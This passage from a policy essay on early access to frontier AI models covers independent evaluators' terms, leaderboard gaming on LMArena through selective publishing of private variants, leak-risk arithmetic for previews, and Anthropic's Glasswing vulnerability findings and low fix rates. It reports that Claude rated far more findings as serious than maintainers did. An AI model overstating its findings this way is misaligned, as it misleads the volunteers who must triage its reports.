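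Epoch has since published who funded the problems and who can see them, and it has withheld part of a later, harder set from OpenAI. Evaluators' rights to disclose seem to have improved more generally. In 2024 Epoch's contract stopped it from naming its sponsor, but in 2026 METR and Apollo both negotiated the right to describe the conditions they worked under.

### The best of 27 variants

LMArena runs a popular leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Developers could test unreleased models there privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4. Because developers didn't have to publish every result, they could test many variants and reveal only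 the best.

This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating is an estimate with some random error, and the highest of many estimates is usually one that was lucky. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* equally good variants scores on average

true level + *c* × standard error

where *c* is 0 for a single variant, about 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

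The standard error depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the error in a model's win rate is 0.5 ÷ √3,000, or about 0.9 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error is a little over 6 points. The best of 27 variants would appear about 13 points better than it is. With 1,000 votes each, the advantage would be about 22 points. These are small differences in quality, but the models at the top of a leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

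Singh and colleagues tried a version of this by entering two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. Developers can use such data to train models that voters prefer. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result too, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

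LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public for more than a year and that any developer could use it. It disputed some of the paper's figures and argued that private testing helps developers find the version people like best. That last point is reasonable, because if the variants really differ, picking the winner also picks a better model, and only part of its high score is luck. The part due to luck disappears once the released model collects enough new votes, provided the leaderboard stops counting the old ones.

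Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, on LMArena's leaderboard, where it ranked second. The version the public could download ranked around thirtieth. LMArena said Meta hadn't interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected, and tightened the rules. It later began marking some scores from private testing as provisional until the released model had received enough new votes.

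The arena has also come to depend on developers as customers. It started as a university project, but in 2025 it became a company, raised $100 million and began selling evaluations to developers, including companies that it ranks. It could limit the damage by publishing how many variants each developer has tested, so that readers could make the correction above themselves.

### What would happen without early access?

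Defenders of these arrangements can reply that a dependent evaluation is better than none, and METR's own records support them. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with the developers. The other three covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could download without permission, but only once they were public. Its results for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out six to seven weeks after the models did, whereas its evaluation of GPT-5 was ready on launch day.

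Outsiders could never answer some questions without access from the company. A subscription doesn't let them test a company's internal monitoring, and they can't tell from the public version of a risk report that the private version was worded less confidently. A model that only a company's own staff use may never go on sale. If METR had refused Anthropic's terms in August, the public would have had neither the redacted evidence nor METR's conclusion.

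Evaluators should probably accept imperfect access, but not whatever terms a developer offers. The worst term is a veto over what they publish, because it can hide the existence of a problem as well as the details. Reporters who accepted the FDA's ban on seeking outside comment also got their information early, and most of their readers never learned about the condition. Evaluators should be more willing to refuse access if they can't disclose its conditions.

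Developers could publish the contracts, promise a minimum testing time and explain any change of scope in the final report without revealing trade secrets. Once a model is public, evaluators without early access can repeat some of the tests. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Separating evaluations from launches would also help, because a developer has most to lose from a bad result at launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. METR sent each developer a private report, and the developers approved which confidential facts METR could disclose before it wrote a public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically,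 whether or not anyone is releasing a model. A developer that pulled out of the next round would be conspicuous if its competitors stayed in.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends going further, with continuous embedded assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate problems. Suppose METR found something dangerous at Anthropic and the company redacted the evidence as a trade secret. METR could tell the public that its conclusion depended on information it couldn't share, but it would need someone outside the company who was allowed to see the evidence and had the power to act on it. In the US, CAISI would be the obvious choice if it had a permanent leader and some independence from the White House.

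## How long should the early period last, and how many people should be in it?

Giving more people early access to a model for longer lets them fix more flaws and leaves fewer companies waiting, but it also makes a leak more likely. The risk of a leak is easy to calculate from a few assumed numbers, but the benefit is harder to measure. So far, the benefit seems to depend more on how fast people can repair software than on how long they have the model.

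### Adding up the risk

Suppose that everyone with early access has the same small chance of leaking something each week, and that one person's leak has nothing to do with anyone else's. Then:

expected leaks = people × weeks × chance of a leak per person per week

chance of at least one leak = 1 − e^(−expected leaks)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If previews average 0.8 leaks each, the chance of at least one leak in a given preview is below 80%, because some previews would have two or three leaks and others none.

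If 50 organisations with 40 users each get a four-week preview, and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something in a given week, the expected number of leaks is 2,000 × 4 × 0.0001 = 0.8, and the chance of at least one is 55%. All these inputs are assumptions, so the table shows the effect of changing each one separately.

| Case | People | Weeks | Weekly chance per person | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one |
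|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 200 organisations | 8,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 10 users per organisation | 500 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Two weeks | 2,000 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Twelve weeks | 2,000 | 12 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 91% |
| More careful users | 2,000 | 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Less careful users | 2,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | Over 99.9% |

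Halving the number of people reduces the risk as much as halving the number of weeks. To keep the chance of a leak below 10% at the starting rate, a developer could allow about 1,050 person-weeks, such as 260 people for four weeks.

Once a leak is almost certain, inviting more people barely changes the chance of at least one leak, but it still adds leaks. If a developer only wants to protect a launch date, it may as well invite everyone, since one leak reveals the date to the world. It has more reason to limit the group if it wants to control who uses the model, because each new leak can give access to a different group of outsiders.

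The weekly chance is the hardest number to estimate. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a similar model to estimate how long conspiracies can stay secret. Its rates come from three exposed secrets, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, and range from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. The starting case assumes about 52 in 10,000 per year, more than 20 times Grimes's highest rate. At that highest rate, the chance of a leak would be only 4% for the 50 organisations and 14% for 200.

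Grimes's rates are probably too low for most leaks about AI models, because he counted only leaks that exposed a whole secret, not smaller ones such as a tester telling a friend one benchmark score. But his highest rate may be more accurate for sharing a login, since a tester could lose a job for doing that.

Glasswing provides a rough check on the assumed leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per person-week. The first 50 or so organisations had Mythos Preview for eight weeks after its announcement, and about 200 then had it for at most one more week before the release of Fable 5. If each had 40 users, that makes up to 24,000 person-weeks and, at the assumed rate, 2.4 expected leaks. The chance of no leaks would then be only 9%, yet no public report blames a partner's employee for giving outsiders the model during that time. The assumed rate is therefore probably too high for leaks of access, unless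 some of them stayed secret.

### When everyone uses the same contractor

Leaks aren't independent if many recipients rely on the same weak contractor. Suppose every organisation in the preview uses the same contractor, which has a 10% chance of a break-in that exposes the model. Cutting the group from 50 organisations to five lowers the risk of a leak through the users themselves from 55% to 8%, but the total risk only from 60% to 17%. Switching to a secure contractor would then reduce the risk more than cutting the group again, from five organisations to one.

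A shared weakness can also make leaks rarer but larger. If there is a 10% chance of a break-in that would expose eight accounts at once, the expected number of leaked accounts is 0.8, as in the starting case, but there is a 90% chance that nothing leaks. A developer that looks only at the average would miss this difference.

The risk may also vary from week to week. The Discord group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, so ending the preview a month earlier would not have kept them out.

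### What Glasswing found and how much of it people fixed

Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May 2026. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Mozilla repaired the 271 it found in Firefox, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. But Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can't count the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own software.

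The record is much better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Outside security firms check some of the findings before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
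|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers each week fixed about 23 flaws and received about 149 new reports. At that pace, the backlog will keep growing no matter how long Anthropic restricts the model.

In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been patched, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that it might have missed some unannounced patches. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

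Companies can move faster when they repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use, so these repairs didn't depend on early access.

### Are the repairs as few as critics say?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports much worse results. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes by November. It also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

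The low figure comes from a public ledger in which Anthropic tracks individual reports. Cornelißen explains that only 217 flaws have the status "fixed" there, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, even if they never replied. This difference also explains much of the apparent stall. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded a total of 421 on Anthropic's dashboard in September, so by that measure maintainers fixed another 208 flaws in about eight weeks.

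The critics have a stronger case about the quality of the findings. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed were valid, but those were only about 17% of the total. The valid findings also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

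Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had an even less encouraging experience. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34, of which 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. This is only one project, and curl's code may be unusually well checked, but volunteers still had to spend time on every false alarm. Nearly 5,000 reports have gone out unchecked because maintainers asked for everything at once.

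VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because successful repairs would also keep attackers from using them.

A fix protects only the people who install it. The telecoms company Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws detected on their systems that attackers were already known to exploit (reported in Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). The benefit of early access therefore keeps growing after the early period only if users update their software.

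### Embargoes in software security

People who find software flaws have long faced a similar choice about timing. If they publish immediately, attackers learn about the flaw before the maker can fix it, but the maker may never fix a flaw that is kept secret indefinitely. The usual compromise is to tell the maker privately and set a deadline for publication.

Google's security research team, Project Zero, gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a security flaw. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise, the report "will become public at the deadline", as the team tells the maker at the start (Google Project Zero, 2019). Anthropic also allows 90 days, but waits around 45 days after a fix before publishing details.

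Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each flaw report within about a week of making it, without giving the technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a repair often has to pass from one company to another before it reaches users. Those companies learn from the announcement that a repair is coming. An AI developer could similarly announce that a preview has begun and when it will end, without describing the model.

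The makers of Linux operating systems use a much shorter embargo. They share advance warnings on a private mailing list, where Openwall (2012) limited embargoes to 14 days, or up to 19 if they would otherwise end on an awkward day of the week. The member organisations are publicly named and include Debian, Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft (Openwall, *Operating system distribution security contact lists*).

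A deadline does little good unless someone checks that it is met. In 2023 the median embargo on that list was seven days across 86 reports, but several ran far past the limit, and Openwall (2023) discovered them only when it compiled statistics that members had stopped keeping.

Embargoes can also end early without anyone breaking a promise. In late April 2026 Hyunwoo Kim reported two Linux flaws, together called Dirty Frag, that could give an ordinary user full control of a computer. The embargo was due to last until 12 May. On 7 May Kim sent the details to the private list, and Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that an unrelated person published one of the flaws the same day, with a working attack. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that this was an accident, caused by another developer who had been working on a similar flaw, although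 it looked like a leak from the list. Kim then published everything, with the maintainers' agreement, before all the patches were ready.

The leak calculation leaves out this kind of independent discovery. The risk of it grows over time, even if only two people know the secret, and as AI models improve. Garrity found that 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Since October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly because it receives so many. A 90-day embargo still gives makers useful time to fix serious flaws, but it is less likely than it used to be to last the full 90 days.

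### When is another week worth it?

An extra week of early access is worthwhile if the repairs made that week prevent more harm than the extra leaks cause. With 2,000 users and the assumed leak rate, another week adds 0.2 expected leaks, so the average leak must do less than five times as much harm as a week's repairs prevent. With 8,000 users, it adds 0.8 expected leaks, and the threshold falls to 1.25 times. The extra week also disadvantages everyone still waiting for access, which further weakens the case for it.

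Nobody can yet measure either kind of harm reliably, but comparing them helps to separate cases. A leaked launch date does little harm, so a few weeks of useful repairs easily justify that risk. If a leak gave a criminal group an unrestricted hacking model, the harm could outweigh the benefit of many weeks of repairs.

Ending the early period doesn't remove that danger if criminals then get the same model. Some attackers might get the model during the early period, but all of them would be able to get it after a general release without safeguards like those in Fable 5.

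Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. After that, attackers may get equivalent tools elsewhere, and restricting access to one model would give little protection while still keeping it from most defenders.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Effect on leaks | Effect on fairness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer named recipients | Fewer | Worse | Fewer people to find and fix flaws |
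| Published list of recipients | Possibly more | Better | Attackers learn whom to target |
| Fixed end, release by default | Fewer | Better | Repairs or safeguards may not be ready |
| Staggered access | Fewer than admitting everyone at the start | Worse for late groups | Late groups have less time |
| Simultaneous access | More, unless the period is shorter | Better | No small trial to catch early faults |
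| Open criteria with an appeal | More if more people qualify | Better | Staff time and slower decisions |
| Regulator as gatekeeper | More officials know the secret | Better only if it explains its decisions | Delay and political pressure |

Giving access to fewer named people is the most direct way to reduce leaks. If each of the 50 organisations had ten users instead of 40, the chance of a leak would fall from 55% to 18% without excluding any company. Britain's list of early recipients of GDP figures grew to about 50 names, so a developer needs a firm maximum as well as a list.

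Publishing participants' names would make favouritism easier to notice but wouldn't stop leaks. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said its partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets. Anthropic named none of the roughly 150 organisations it added in June. The Linux list suggests that well-known companies can tolerate being named, though its members warn one another about flaws rather than share a tool for finding them. One compromise would be to publish the names when the early period ends.

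A fixed end to early access reduces both leaks and unfairness, since it limits how long people have to keep the secret and how long everyone else has to wait. De Mooy proposed something similar for the federal government's 30-day review. Releasing the model by default at that point matters because otherwise the people who benefit from the delay can keep asking for more time. The danger is that a model capable of hacking may reach the public before its safeguards work. A developer could allow itself one extension, with a published reason, but repeated extensions would remove the limit.

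Whether access should be staggered or simultaneous depends on what the early period is for. Giving 200 organisations the model for one week creates the same leak risk as giving it to 50 organisations for four weeks, and leaves out far fewer companies. The shorter, wider preview is clearly better for a chatbot or a coding tool. But one week is too short for a hacking model if even successful patches take two weeks on average.

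A developer can compromise by staggering access. If it admits 50 organisations a week for four weeks, the total is 20,000 person-weeks, compared with 32,000 if all 200 start at once. This lowers the chance of a leak from 96% to 86%, but the first group gets four weeks of access and the last gets one. The developer should at least start with the organisations that need the most time to make repairs, not its biggest customers.

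Open criteria help companies that don't know anyone at the developer. Under its published rules for verified security users, Anthropic gives applicants who qualify for a lower tier access to it while considering them for a higher one. But when rejected applicants reapply, Anthropic decides again. A real appeal would go to someone outside the company, though a two-week preview could easily end before the appeal was decided. For short previews, a successful appeal could guarantee a place in the next one.

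Letting a regulator, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access would remove the commercial reasons for favouring some recipients. Toh and Jain describe developers as fast but without independent verification, and regulators as authoritative but slow and imprecise. They prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to set the tiers and check the evidence. That seems the best of the three in principle, but the American institute has lost much of its independence, and a government that keeps its criteria secret can be as unfair as a company.

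### Where fairness and secrecy conflict

Suppose a developer gives 50 organisations a hacking model for four weeks and then, for fairness, lets another 150 join for the last week. Adding them raises the expected number of leaks from 0.8 to 1.4 and the chance of at least one from 55% to 75%. Better criteria or an honest regulator can make the choice of newcomers fairer, but neither makes the newcomers less likely to leak.

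Sharing a model's findings instead of the model itself avoids some of this conflict. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. A dishonest customer can leak its own results but has no general hacking tool to pass on.

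This works only for tasks that a developer can package in advance. A hospital can use it to check its software, but a researcher investigating a new kind of attack needs to use the model directly. It also doesn't help a startup that wants to build a product with the newest model. The fairest solution in that case is usually to give the startup and its competitors a preview of a few days at the same time.
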